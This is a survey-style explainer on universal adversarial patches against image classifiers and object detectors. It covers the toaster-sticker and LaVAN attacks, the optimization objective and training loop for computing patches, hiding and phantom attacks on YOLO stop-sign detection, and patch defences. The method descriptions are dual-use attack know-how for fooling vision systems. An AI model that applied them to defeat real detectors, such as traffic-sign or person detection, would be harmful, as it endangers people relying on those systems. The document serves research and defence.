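# Universal adversarial patches against image classifiers and object detectors

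## What is a universal adversarial patch, and what does it attack?

A universal adversarial patch is a small pattern, printed or digital, that makes a computer-vision model err on almost any picture in which it appears. The attacker computes it once and can then reuse it in scenes that were not used to compute it. In the best-known demonstration, from *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it and gave the photograph to VGG16, an image-recognition network, which classified it as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker beside the banana and took the picture again, the network classified it as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

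The computed pattern produced the label "toaster" far more often than an ordinary picture of a toaster did, which suggests that the sticker did not work simply as a picture of a toaster. Brown and colleagues tested the ordinary picture by pasting it into test images at random places and in a range of sizes, with 400 images for each size. Later work extended the idea to object detectors, which locate and label every object in a scene. By 2025 there was enough of this work for Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, to build a benchmark from 13 patch attacks and 11 detectors, with 94,000 images.

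### How a patch differs from adversarial noise

Adversarial patches are a kind of adversarial example, an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In earlier adversarial examples, the changes are nearly invisible. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted every pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, each in whichever direction raised the model's error. In the standard illustration, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, these changes make the model label a photograph of a panda "gibbon". The noise has to be computed separately for each photograph.

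Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, removed this last restriction. They looked for a single noise image v to add to every picture x, under two conditions:

- the noise stays faint: ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, where ξ is a limit on its size;
- it changes the model's label k for most pictures: P[k(x + v) ≠ k(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is the share of pictures on which it may fail.

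They computed such noise from 10,000 pictures, changing each colour value by at most 10 on a scale that runs to 255, and tested it on 50,000 others. It changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on the network. The noise alters every pixel, so the natural way to apply it is to tamper with the image data between the camera and the model. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, call this a digital attack. A physical attack changes something in front of the camera.

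A patch makes the opposite trade. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, describe it with a mask, a grid m that holds 1 inside the patch area and 0 everywhere else. If p is the pattern, the altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p,

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Outside the mask the picture stays exactly as it was. Inside it the pattern replaces the picture completely and may take any colour an image can have. Anyone can see the result, which is the price of the method, but it also fits on a sticker. Brown and colleagues doubted that visibility would put an attacker off, since many systems run without a person checking each input, and a person who did notice the sticker might take it for art.

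### What "universal" covers

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) uses "universal" for noise that carries over to different images "as opposed to models", and the same reading suits patches. As the δ in the definition above shows, a universal patch need only work on most images, and these are mostly images that resemble the ones used to compute it.

Universality is separate from the other properties a patch may have. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) wanted a pattern that would hide people from detectors and listed universality as one of five requirements. The pattern also had to work on different models, on models trained with different data, from different distances and angles, and after printing on a real object.

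In practice, a patch can have one of these properties without the others. When Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, first tried to make a detector overlook a stop sign, their pattern failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the frame. They fixed this by placing and rotating the sign at random while computing the pattern. The toaster patch was trained this way from the start, yet its makers still recommended keeping the printed sticker within 20 degrees of upright. They also tried it on a phone app whose model they had not used in making the patch, where it worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Because that test changed both the model and the camera, it doesn't show which change made the patch less effective.

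Some papers use "universal" more loosely. Sharma and colleagues use it to mean independence from the image or from the model, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their noise "doubly universal" because it also changed 39% to 74% of labels on networks other than the one they had computed it for. The narrow meaning is safer, because success on one model is poor evidence of success on another. Universal attacks are also generally weaker than attacks made for one particular image, according to *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Attackers accept this because they can apply a universal pattern to new pictures without further access to the model.

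### What a classifier computes

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. An image classifier turns the grid into one score for each class on a fixed list, then rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The class with the highest probability is the model's label, and that probability is its confidence. If "toaster" gets 99%, "banana" can get at most 1%, so the classifier cannot indicate that a picture contains both. Much of the work on patches uses ImageNet, which has 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

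The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, millions of numbers that are set during training. Training runs a photograph with a known label through the network and computes a loss, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The loss is about 0.03 if that probability is 97% and about 4.6 if it is 1%. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. Training moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of photographs. Attackers also use backpropagation, but they keep the parameters fixed, compute how the loss changes with each pixel of the patch, and adjust those pixels.

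A convolutional network, such as VGG16, slides small filters across the picture, and each filter computes a value from a few neighbouring pixels at a time. Later layers apply filters to the values from earlier layers, so each new value depends on a larger area of the picture.

The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced, cuts the picture into squares, often of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers called a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 tokens. An operation called attention combines information from all of them in every layer, however far apart they lie. (Papers on transformers also call the squares "patches", which has nothing to do with adversarial ones.)

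### What a detector computes

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. To produce this list, it scores many candidate boxes, which are possible object locations across the whole image, and discards most of them.

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") does this in one pass through a convolutional network, which makes it a one-stage detector. The first version, by Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, laid a grid of 7 by 7 cells over the picture and predicted two boxes per cell, 98 in all. Its successor YOLOv2, a frequent target of patch research, uses a finer grid in the configuration that Eykholt and colleagues attacked: 19 by 19 cells with five boxes each, or 1,805 candidates. For each box the network outputs:

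- four numbers for position and size;
- an objectness score, the estimated probability that the box contains any object at all;
- a probability for each of 80 classes.

The detector multiplies each box's objectness score by its highest class probability, so a box with an objectness of 0.6 that is 90% "person" scores 0.54. The detector discards boxes that score below a confidence threshold, which Eykholt and colleagues set at 0.1.

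Several of the surviving boxes usually surround the same object, so the detector removes duplicates with non-maximum suppression. This step keeps the box with the highest score, discards the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats the process with the remaining boxes. Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) splits detection into two stages. The first network, called the region proposal network, considers nine boxes of different sizes and shapes at every position, which gives roughly 20,000 boxes for a picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels. It gives each box an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains an object, whatever its class. Non-maximum suppression cuts these boxes to about 2,000. In normal use, the 300 with the highest scores go on to a second network,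 which classifies them and refines their edges. A patch can therefore attack either stage, because an object missing from the proposals is never classified.

Not every detector follows this scheme. Some use the class confidence instead of a separate objectness score, and Nguyen and colleagues note that transformer-based detectors such as DETR don't need non-maximum suppression. The older designs are still important. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists YOLO among the most widely used detectors for real-time work such as autonomous driving and video surveillance. Most of these models cover each object with many candidate boxes, which is a large part of why detectors resist patches better than classifiers do.

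### What the attacker wants

An attack on a classifier can only change the label. The attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong label, as with the toaster, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. A detector can fail in more ways, and papers use different names for them. A hiding attack makes the detector miss real objects. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) calls this "object-vanishing", and Eykholt and colleagues call it a "disappearance attack". A phantom attack makes the detector report an object that is not there. Other papers call this "fabrication", "creation" or, in *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), "appearing". A mislabeling attack leaves the box in place and changes its class. *TOG* (2020), a study of attacks on real-time detectors, has a clear example of mislabeling.

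| Goal | Model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change the label | Classifier | A sticker beside a banana turns "banana" (97%) into "toaster" (99%) (Brown and colleagues) |
| Hide an object | Detector | With a printed poster over a stop sign, YOLOv2 misses the sign in 202 of 236 indoor video frames (Eykholt and colleagues) |
| Create a phantom | Detector | With several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLOv2 reports stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video (Eykholt and colleagues) |
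| Mislabel an object | Detector | A person and the bicycle under them both come out as "bus", with at least 95% confidence (*TOG*) |

Two of these examples only loosely fit the definition of a universal patch. The poster covers the entire face of the sign and is designed only for stop signs, and the bus example used noise spread over the picture. They illustrate the goals but don't show that a small reusable patch achieves them equally well. Nguyen and colleagues list another goal, slowing a detector down by flooding its clean-up step with boxes for nonexistent objects.

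### What the attacker knows, and how to score the result

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the attacked model's parameters and can use them to compute gradients. The toaster sticker was a white-box attack on VGG16, one of the five networks on which Brown and colleagues had trained it. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and has to train the patch on a different model, called a surrogate, or use the attacked model's outputs for trial inputs. Brown and colleagues also tested a black-box attack by training a patch on four networks and testing it on a fifth. Success on a model that wasn't used to train the patch is called transfer. The term "grey-box" has no settled meaning. Guesmi and colleagues classify transfer attacks as grey-box, while Nguyen and colleagues use the term when the attacker has partial knowledge of the model.

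The simplest score is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack reaches its stated goal. For the stop-sign poster, that is 202 frames out of 236, or 85.6%. For a detector, the figure depends on the confidence threshold. The default is 25% for YOLOv2 and 80% for the Faster R-CNN implementation that Eykholt and colleagues used. A patch that lowers a box's confidence from 85% to 75% would count as a success at the 80% threshold but a failure at the 25% threshold.

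Average precision (AP) summarizes the trade-off between a detector's precision and recall for one class over all thresholds, so no single threshold has to be chosen. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A box usually counts as correct if its IoU with the true box reaches a set minimum, often 0.5. Suppose a set of pictures shows ten people. At a strict threshold, the detector reports five boxes, all correct, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. At a looser threshold, it reports twelve boxes, nine of them correct, so precision falls to 75% and recall rises to 90%. A successful hiding attack lowers AP.

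The mean of AP over all classes is mAP, the figure usually reported for a detector. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 test pictures, with 20 classes, Redmon and colleagues reported 63.4% for YOLO at 45 pictures a second, and Ren and colleagues reported 73.2% for Faster R-CNN at about five, on different hardware. Some papers define the terms differently. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, use AP for the average over classes at one IoU minimum and mAP for the average of those values over several minimums, so two papers can have different numbers under the same name for the same detector.

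## How can one pattern fool a classifier on almost any picture?

An attacker who wants to fool a classifier on one photograph can raise the target class's probability on that photograph and stop there. Brown and colleagues raised it on average instead, over many photographs and over many positions, sizes and angles of the patch. A pattern that relies on one particular background does badly on such an average, so the computation moves away from it. The patch they looked for is

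p̂ = arg max_p E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The symbols are easiest to read from the inside outwards:

- p is the patch, a small grid of colour values;
- x is a photograph from a training set X;
- t is a random transformation of the patch, such as a rotation or a change of size, and T is the range of transformations allowed;
- l is a random location in the picture, and L is the range of locations;
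- A(p, x, l, t) is the finished picture, with the transformed patch pasted over x at l;
- ŷ is the target class, and Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability that the classifier gives it for the finished picture;
- E is the average over all these random choices;
- arg max_p picks the patch for which that average is highest, and p̂ is the name for that patch.

The formula for a targeted patch doesn't use the photographs' correct labels, so the attacker needs a set of pictures but doesn't have to label them.

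Averaging the logarithm of the probability, rather than the probability itself, pushes the result towards a patch that works on every picture. If one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 99% on four pictures and 0.01% on a fifth, while another gives it 70% on all five, the plain average favours the first patch, 79% to 70%. The average of the logarithms favours the second, −0.36 to −1.85, because the logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero. A patch that leaves a few pictures almost unaffected therefore scores badly.

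Athalye and colleagues had already introduced averaging over transformations, which they called expectation over transformation, and used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" from many angles. Brown and colleagues added the average over photographs, and their transformations were shifts, rotations and changes of size. Later work used a wider range of transformations. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, rotated their patches by up to 20 degrees, scaled them to between 25% and 125% of their original size, sheared them, varied their brightness and contrast, and added random noise and a simulated crease in cloth. Each added transformation makes the patch more robust to one kind of disturbance, but the optimization then has to satisfy one more condition with the same few pixels.

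### The training loop

No computer can try every combination of photograph, position and transformation, so the program estimates the average from random samples. It repeats five steps, usually thousands of times:

1. Sample: it draws a few photographs and, for each one, a random position, size and angle.
2. Paste: it transforms the patch accordingly and overwrites that part of the photograph.
3. Score: it runs the finished pictures through the classifier and takes the logarithm of the target's probability for each.
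4. Update: using backpropagation, the program moves the patch's pixels, and nothing else, a small step in the direction that raises the average score.
5. Clip: if a colour value has risen above 1 or fallen below 0, the ends of the scale that an image can hold, the program sets it back to 1 or 0.

The last two steps amount to

p ← clip(p + α · g)

where g is the gradient of the average score and α is the step size. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, describe a common variant that keeps only the sign of each number in g, so every colour value moves by exactly α. With α at 0.01, a value of 0.995 that should rise would reach 1.005, and clipping would return it to 1.

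The update needs the gradient to pass back through the pasting step to the patch's own pixels. If step 2 shrank the patch to half its width, each pasted pixel blends about four patch pixels, each of which gets a share of the gradient. Features that help at most sizes and angles build up, while fine detail that helps only at one size or angle gets conflicting updates from one sample to the next and tends to average out.

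### A toy classifier with five pictures

A classifier simple enough to work through by hand shows why one pattern can be enough. Suppose it has two classes, "banana" and "toaster", and is linear, meaning that it computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the pixel values. On five pictures of bananas, the "banana" score is higher than the "toaster" score by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 points.

In a weighted sum, each part of the picture contributes independently of the other parts. A patch can therefore add the same amount to "toaster" in every picture, leaving aside the pixels it covers. If it adds 6 points wherever it lies, the leads become −4, −3, −2, −1 and 3, so four of the five labels flip to "toaster". The pattern is unrelated to any of the pictures and succeeds because 6 is more than most of the original leads.

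Now suppose the effect depends on where the patch lies. The table compares three patches at random positions. The last column gives the formula's value, with the scores converted to probabilities in the usual way. Values closer to zero are better.

| Points added to "toaster" | Labels that flip | Average success | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 everywhere | 4 of 5 | 80% | −0.71 |
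| 9.5 in the left half, 2.5 in the right half | 5 of 5 on the left, 1 of 5 on the right | 60% | −1.27 |
| 10 at one position in a hundred, 0 elsewhere | 5 of 5 at that position, none elsewhere | 1% | −4.59 |

The patches in the top two rows both add 6 points on average, but the even one flips more labels, because the uneven one's extra strength on the left is mostly wasted on pictures that would have flipped anyway. An attacker who trained and tested at a single fixed position would choose the patch in the bottom row, which works perfectly at that position but is useless everywhere else. Training at random positions rules out that patch.

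Training gives more weight to pictures on which the target is still unlikely, because the logarithm scales each picture's contribution to the update by 1 minus the target's current probability. In the toy example, once the even patch has reached 6 points, the classifier still gives "toaster" a probability of only about 5% on the picture with the 9-point lead. That picture contributes about two thirds of the total, and the four pictures that have already flipped contribute the rest.

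Real networks are nonlinear. Their layers combine the patch with its surroundings, so the same pattern might add 6 points in one picture and 1 in another. A pattern with a large and consistent effect is not guaranteed to exist, and whether training can find one has to be tested by experiment.

### How large the toaster patch had to be

Brown and colleagues ran their experiment on five ImageNet classifiers: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. Besides the black-box test on a fifth network and the toaster photograph, they tried two white-box attacks. They trained and tested one patch on a single network, and trained another on all five together, averaging its success across them. They scored every patch in the same way as the photograph, on 400 pictures for each size and at random positions. With 400 trials, a true success rate of 90% will usually be measured as between 87% and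 93%, so the points on their curve are fairly precise. But each point averages over both pictures and positions, so a rate of 80% could mean that the patch works everywhere on four pictures in five, or on every picture at four positions in five.

The results show how the success rate varies with the share of the picture the patch covers. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) summarize them by saying that a patch made with access to the attacked network has to cover about 10% of the picture to succeed in about 90% of trials. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is a square about 71 pixels wide. A sticker of this size is easy to see, but it leaves the rest of the scene unchanged.

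The toaster photograph is a demanding control, because a large enough one turns the scene into a picture of a toaster and makes "toaster" the right label, yet it did much worse than the adversarial patch. Covering the main object can't explain the results either. A patch that lands on a dog can remove the label "dog", but there is no reason a blank square in the same place would produce "toaster" rather than one of the other 998 classes.

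A universal patch has to cover more of a picture than an attack made for that picture alone. Brown and colleagues compared their patch with an attack by Su and colleagues that changes one pixel in a 32-by-32-pixel picture, or 0.1% of its area. The one-pixel attack changed the label of about 70% of pictures, but Su and colleagues could choose a new pixel and colour for each picture, and they counted any wrong label as a success. Karmon and colleagues note that the success rate fell to between 20% and 30% when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label.

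A disguised patch has to be even larger. Brown and colleagues trained some patches to resemble a tie-dye pattern, inside a mask shaped like a peace sign, while still producing the target label. These patches remained largely effective, but according to Karmon and colleagues, they had to cover 35% of the picture to succeed about 90% of the time, three and a half times the area needed without the disguise. A patch that size in the middle of a photograph would hide most of its contents.

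All of these figures come from patches inserted digitally into image files. For printed patches, Brown and colleagues reported the banana demonstration and a few other scenes but gave no success rate. They suggested that the sticker did poorly on the phone app partly because they had not limited it to colours that printers reproduce well. Sharif and colleagues had used that limit for adversarial glasses frames.

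### A patch that covers 2% of the picture

Karmon and colleagues asked how small a patch could be if it never had to work after being printed, rotated or resized. They attacked one network, Inception v3, with a patch of 42 by 42 pixels that covered just under 2% of each 299 by 299 picture.

They also changed the objective. Instead of the target's probability, they used the raw scores that the network computes before it turns them into probabilities. If M(y | x′) is the raw score of class y for the altered picture x′, the patch should maximize

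M(target | x′) − M(source | x′)

where the source is the class that the network gave the original picture. Each step thus pushes the target up and the correct label down at the same time. (In the version for a single picture, the program pushes down whichever class is on top at that moment.) Karmon and colleagues found that working with raw scores sped up the training. In the toy example, this objective would give all five pictures an equal pull on the update, however far ahead "toaster" already was.

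Karmon and colleagues first trained each patch for one picture and one position, and let its values go beyond the range of valid colours. The network gave the target class at least 90% confidence in 79% of attempts, and gave some wrong label in 98%. But when they shifted a patch by a single pixel, the network returned to the original label with high confidence. A patch also failed on another picture unless they moved a border of the original picture along with it. These patches behaved much like the one in the bottom row of the table above.

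For the universal version, the program chose a random picture from a set of 100 and a random position at each step, and it stopped when the classifier's confidence in the target class had reached 90% in 30 consecutive steps. Karmon and colleagues trained patches for 14 target classes this way and pasted each into the bottom right corner of 100 new pictures, where a patch rarely covers the main object. They ran the whole test with and without clipping.

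| Result on new pictures | Without clipping | With valid colours |
|---|---|---|
| Target class has at least 90% confidence | 43% | 28.3% |
| Target class comes top | 89% | 74.1% |
| Original label no longer comes top | 100% | 78.9% |

Only the right-hand column matters for security, because no camera or image file can deliver the values behind the other column. Karmon and colleagues compare unclipped noise to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. With valid colours, a patch covering a fiftieth of the picture still made its target the top label in 74.1% of trials. It displaced the original label in 78.9% of trials, so the target nearly always took its place. More than half of the patch's successes had confidence below 90%, so a system that ignored answers below that level would have rejected them.

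Position still mattered after this training. Karmon and colleagues slid the unclipped patches across the test pictures in steps of two pixels, and the target reached 90% confidence at 83% of positions on average, compared with 43% of pictures in the corner test. The corner seems to have been harder than most positions, perhaps because a patch there leaves the main object in full view.

LaVAN's patch covers 2% of the picture and has a success rate of 74%, while Brown's covers 10% and succeeds about 90% of the time. Area alone doesn't show which method is more efficient, because the tasks also differed. Brown's patch had to work at many sizes and angles, while LaVAN's stayed upright at one size and worked only on the network it was trained on. Most of the saving in area probably comes from this easier task, which is also how Karmon and colleagues explain it.

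### Easy and hard targets

Results varied widely between target classes around the average of 74%. For patches with valid colours, Karmon and colleagues tabulated the average probability that each target reached on each class of test picture. "Baseball" averaged above 0.9 on most classes, but "volcano" averaged 0.2 or less on most of them, and "monitor" did only slightly better. On pictures of bananas, the baseball patch reached 0.98, the monitor patch 0.32 and the volcano patch 0.06.

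Karmon and colleagues suggest that a baseball is an easier target than a volcano because it is recognizable from local detail, such as its stitching, which fits into a small square, while a volcano is a shape that fills the scene. Many of their patches look like miniature versions of the target, with fur, eyes or a beak, which gives the idea some support. They tried 14 of the 1,000 classes, so they offer it only as a conjecture. Restricting the patch to valid colours may also make volcano a harder target. In the one example they show in full, a volcano patch without that restriction worked at almost every position on a picture of a gondola.

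Some pictures resisted nearly every patch. On academic gowns, the baseball patch averaged 0.18 and none of the other thirteen averaged more than 0.02. The patches did almost as badly on hatchets, except for the baseball patch, which averaged 0.50. These pictures are like the ones with a 9-point lead in the toy example. But the 100 test pictures were spread over dozens of classes, so each average probably comes from only a handful of photographs.

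The differences between targets have not gone away. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) repeats Brown's targeted attack on a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, which means that its developers trained it on attacked pictures to make it more robust. The patches covered 10% of the pixels, at random positions. Their success depended heavily on the target:

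| Target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Teddy bear | 83.7% |
| Umbrella | 68.5% |
| Balloon | 67.2% |
| Tench (a fish) | 43.8% |
| Throne | 24.2% |

The two ends of this list fit the conjecture about local detail, since a teddy bear is mostly fur and a face, and a throne is a large object with a characteristic outline. The classes in between fit it less clearly. Either way, the success rate for a single target, such as Brown's toaster, is weak evidence of how vulnerable a classifier is to targeted patches in general.

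### Patches against current classifiers

The networks that Brown and Karmon attacked date from 2014 to 2016. Newer classifiers are more accurate, and many are vision transformers, but the same training loop works on them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested Brown's kind of patch on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer that labels 80.5% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels, about 3% of the picture, reduced its accuracy to 3.6%, and a patch of 50 by 50 pixels reduced it to 1.2%. DINOv2, a transformer that learned from unlabelled pictures before its developers added a classifier, fell from 83.8% to 7.2% with the smaller patch. LaVAN patches of 40 by 40 pixels reduced ViT-B/16 to 7.4% and DINOv2 to 13.0%.

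The tables in *STRAP-ViT* list an impossible accuracy of 100.3%, and several rows are identical for two different attacks, so these numbers may not be fully reliable. Still, a fall of more than 70 points is far larger than such errors would normally explain. Accuracy also falls with any wrong label, so the figures don't measure how often the patch produced its target label.

Other recent measurements are much milder, mainly because the patches were not made for the models under test. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, took a ready-made universal patch with the target "plate" from a public collection, ImageNet-Patch, and pasted it at random positions. It covered 5% of the picture. Among pictures that each classifier had labelled correctly, the patch caused an error in:

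- 57% for ResNet-18;
- 48% for MobileNet-V2;
- 39% for ResNet-50, and 36% for a version with adversarial training;
- 37% for EfficientNet-B1.

These rates count any wrong label, and Kimhi and colleagues give no figures for a plain square of the same size, so some of the errors may come just from covering the object. The result at a random position also depends on where the patch happens to land. In their data for an ordinary ResNet-50, 84% of pictures had at least one position where the same patch caused an error.

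Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested ten patches from the same collection and counted a success only when the classifier gave the intended label. The patches succeeded 46% of the time on ResNet-18, one of the three networks they were trained on, but 7% of the time on ResNet-50 and 0.7% on ViT-B/16. They lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy only slightly, from 85.1% to 82.7%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured an accuracy of 3.6% with a patch made for that model, which suggests that the low success rate on ViT-B/16 has more to do with poor transfer than with any general resistance to patches.

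Cools and colleagues attacked newer models still, including DINOv3, but on a simpler task. They retrained four vision transformers to decide whether a picture shows a person, then trained a patch against each one to lower the probability of "person". The patch made the models miss the person in:

- 99.97% of pictures for DINO, the first model of that family;
- 66.4% for a ViT-B/16 that had learned from ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes;
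- 65.2% for DINOv3;
- 40.0% for a ViT-B/16 that had learned from a larger version of ImageNet.

Cools and colleagues take the last figure as a sign that more varied training data makes a model more robust. That is possible, but their patches covered 30% to 60% of the picture, which can hide much of a person. Without a control patch, we can't tell how many of the misses came from the pattern.

The highest rate on a large group of modern models comes from *X-Transfer Attacks*, and it illustrates how hard such figures are to compare. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) covers CLIP models, which classify a picture by finding the written description that matches it best. The attack doesn't fix the patch's area in advance. It learns the mask together with the pattern, adding a penalty for every pixel that the mask covers:

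minimize E_x [attack loss] + α‖m‖₁ + β(TV(m) + TV(Δ))

Here m is the mask, ‖m‖₁ is its total area, Δ is the pattern, and TV measures how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ. The weights α and β set the penalties on area and roughness, and the roughness penalty keeps both the mask and the pattern smooth. On nine CLIP models not used in training, the patch removed 48.1% of the original ImageNet accuracy when trained with 16 other models, 54.9% with 32 and 99.9% with 64. But the attackers also lowered α at each stage, to a third of its starting value by the end, so the patch trained with 64 models could grow larger. Without the area of each patch, there is no way to tell how much of the jump from 54.9% to 99.9% came from the extra models and how much from any extra size.

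## Why does a small region override the rest of the picture?

The toaster patch had to cover at least about 10% of the picture to succeed reliably, and the LaVAN patches covered only 2%, so most of the scene stayed visible. Researchers have offered three main explanations for why the label still changes. The patch may be more prominent than any real object, it may produce internal values large enough to dominate an average, or it may contain the visual features the network uses to recognize the target class.

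### The most prominent object

Brown and colleagues attribute the effect to how classifiers learn. A training photograph may show several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network has to learn which object is the most prominent, or salient. They believe a patch exploits this by being much more salient to the network than real objects are.

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, describe the patch more simply as a high-confidence "deep net toaster", even if people see no toaster in it. On this view, the picture contains a banana and something that scores very highly as a toaster. The classifier makes no particular mistake about the banana, but it can give only one label. This would also explain why a photograph of a real toaster did worse than the patch, since nobody had optimized the photograph for its "toaster" score.

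The salience explanation is circular if "salient" only means "able to change the label", so it needs a separate measure of salience.

### Repairing a fooled picture

Karmon and colleagues looked for such a measure by undoing the attack. Their test runs as follows:

1. Take a patched picture that the network mislabels, such as a whale that comes out as "baseball".
2. Compute the gradient of the whale class with respect to every pixel, inside and outside the patch.
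3. Move all the pixels a small step in the direction that favours "whale".
4. Repeat until the network labels the picture "whale" again.
5. Add up the absolute changes at each pixel and draw them as a map.

In a second version, the steps push the picture away from "baseball" instead of towards "whale". If the patch is the most salient thing in the picture, most of the changes should fall on it.

The repairs often changed parts of the picture outside the patch. In the whale picture, many changes fell on the patch, but many others strengthened features of the whale's body. In a picture of a sports car that the network labelled "iPod" with 98% confidence, the repair changed the front of the car and its surroundings but barely changed the patch.

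Karmon and colleagues then repeated the test on 2,800 pictures, half of them with patches in valid colours. In each map they found the 42-by-42-pixel square with the largest total change and checked whether it overlapped the patch, which was the same size. It did in just over 5% of pictures with valid-colour patches and less than 0.2% of the others. When they chose the square by its largest single change instead, the rate was less than 1% for both kinds. A randomly placed square would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time, so only the first of these rates is above chance. The comparison with chance is slightly biased against the patch, because corners usually hold background and the repairs tended to strengthen the main object.

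The result is surprising, but a gradient measures only the effect of a small change to a pixel, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing what is there. It therefore doesn't fully show what caused the label. In the linear toy classifier with the five banana pictures, the gradient at each pixel is that pixel's weight, whatever the picture shows, so a patch could flip the label on its own without changing the gradient map. A repair can also succeed by strengthening the evidence for the whale, even if the evidence against it stays the same.

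Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, point out that the attacker changes only the patch, so the cause of the wrong label must lie inside it. The repair test therefore suggests only that the patch isn't where the label is most sensitive to small changes, which is one meaning of salience. It doesn't show that the patch contributes little.

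### A few large values in an average

How much a region contributes depends on how the network combines its evidence. Near its end, a ResNet-50 describes a 224-pixel picture at 7 by 7 places, averages the 49 descriptions, and computes the class scores from the average. Both steps are linear, apart from a constant, so computing a score at each place and then averaging the scores gives the same result. Suppose a patch affects four of the 49 places:

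| Class | Score at each of the 45 other places | Score at each of the 4 patch places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Banana" | 4 | 0 | 3.67 |
| "Toaster" | 1 | 40 | 4.18 |
| "Toaster", with scores capped at 15 | 1 | 15 | 2.14 |

If each place had one vote, "banana" would win 45 to 4. Averaging the scores makes "toaster" win instead, because nothing limits how much a single place can add. If each place could add at most 15, "banana" would win again.

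The example also suggests why the repair test could miss the patch. The four patch places supply 160 of the 205 points for "toaster", or 78%. But raising "banana" by one point has the same effect on its average at any of the 49 places, so the patch places account for only 8% of the gradient at this layer. (Earlier layers complicate this before it reaches the pixels.)

A method that multiplies gradients by the internal values themselves should therefore find the patch more easily, and in one large test it did. Subramanya and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which draws heatmaps this way, on 50,000 ImageNet pictures with a patch covering 8.2% of each. On average, 76% of the heatmap for the wrong class fell on the patch. These patches were larger than LaVAN's, and the network was a VGG19, which doesn't end in a plain average, so the two tests differ in more than the method. Heatmaps also don't prove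 which region caused the prediction. When the attackers also trained the patch to keep the heatmap away from it, the share fell to 6.8%, but the network still predicted the target class in 78% of pictures.

In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) looked directly at the local scores of a ResNet-50 attacked with patches that covered 3% of the picture and were made separately for each image. They found two weaknesses. First, a small patch can influence places far outside its borders, because each local score can depend on an area of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the whole picture. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the attack raised the share of places with a wrong local prediction from 15.3% to 56.4%. Second, the patches tended to produce extremely large scores for the wrong class.

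A network can classify ordinary pictures almost as accurately without negative or very large local scores. When Xiang and colleagues set negative local scores to zero and capped the rest at 5, the network's accuracy on clean Imagenette pictures fell from 99.6% to 99.0%.

Limiting how far a patch's influence spreads doesn't solve the problem by itself. The network BagNet-17 computes 676 local scores per picture, each from just 17 by 17 pixels, so a patch covering 2% of the picture can affect at most 36 of them. But a large enough score at one place can outweigh all the rest, so with no limit on the scores, Xiang and colleagues could not guarantee the right label for any picture. Once their defence discarded the region with the most evidence for each class, they could prove that for 86.7% of Imagenette pictures, no patch of that size would change the label.

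### Measurements on universal patches

The clearest test on universal patches comes from Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*. They treated the numbers that describe each place as a vector and measured its length, or norm. Their main quantity is

R = max ‖f*‖ / mean ‖f̃‖

where f̃ is the vector at a place in the clean picture and f* is the change that the patch makes to it. R thus compares the largest change with the average length of a clean vector.

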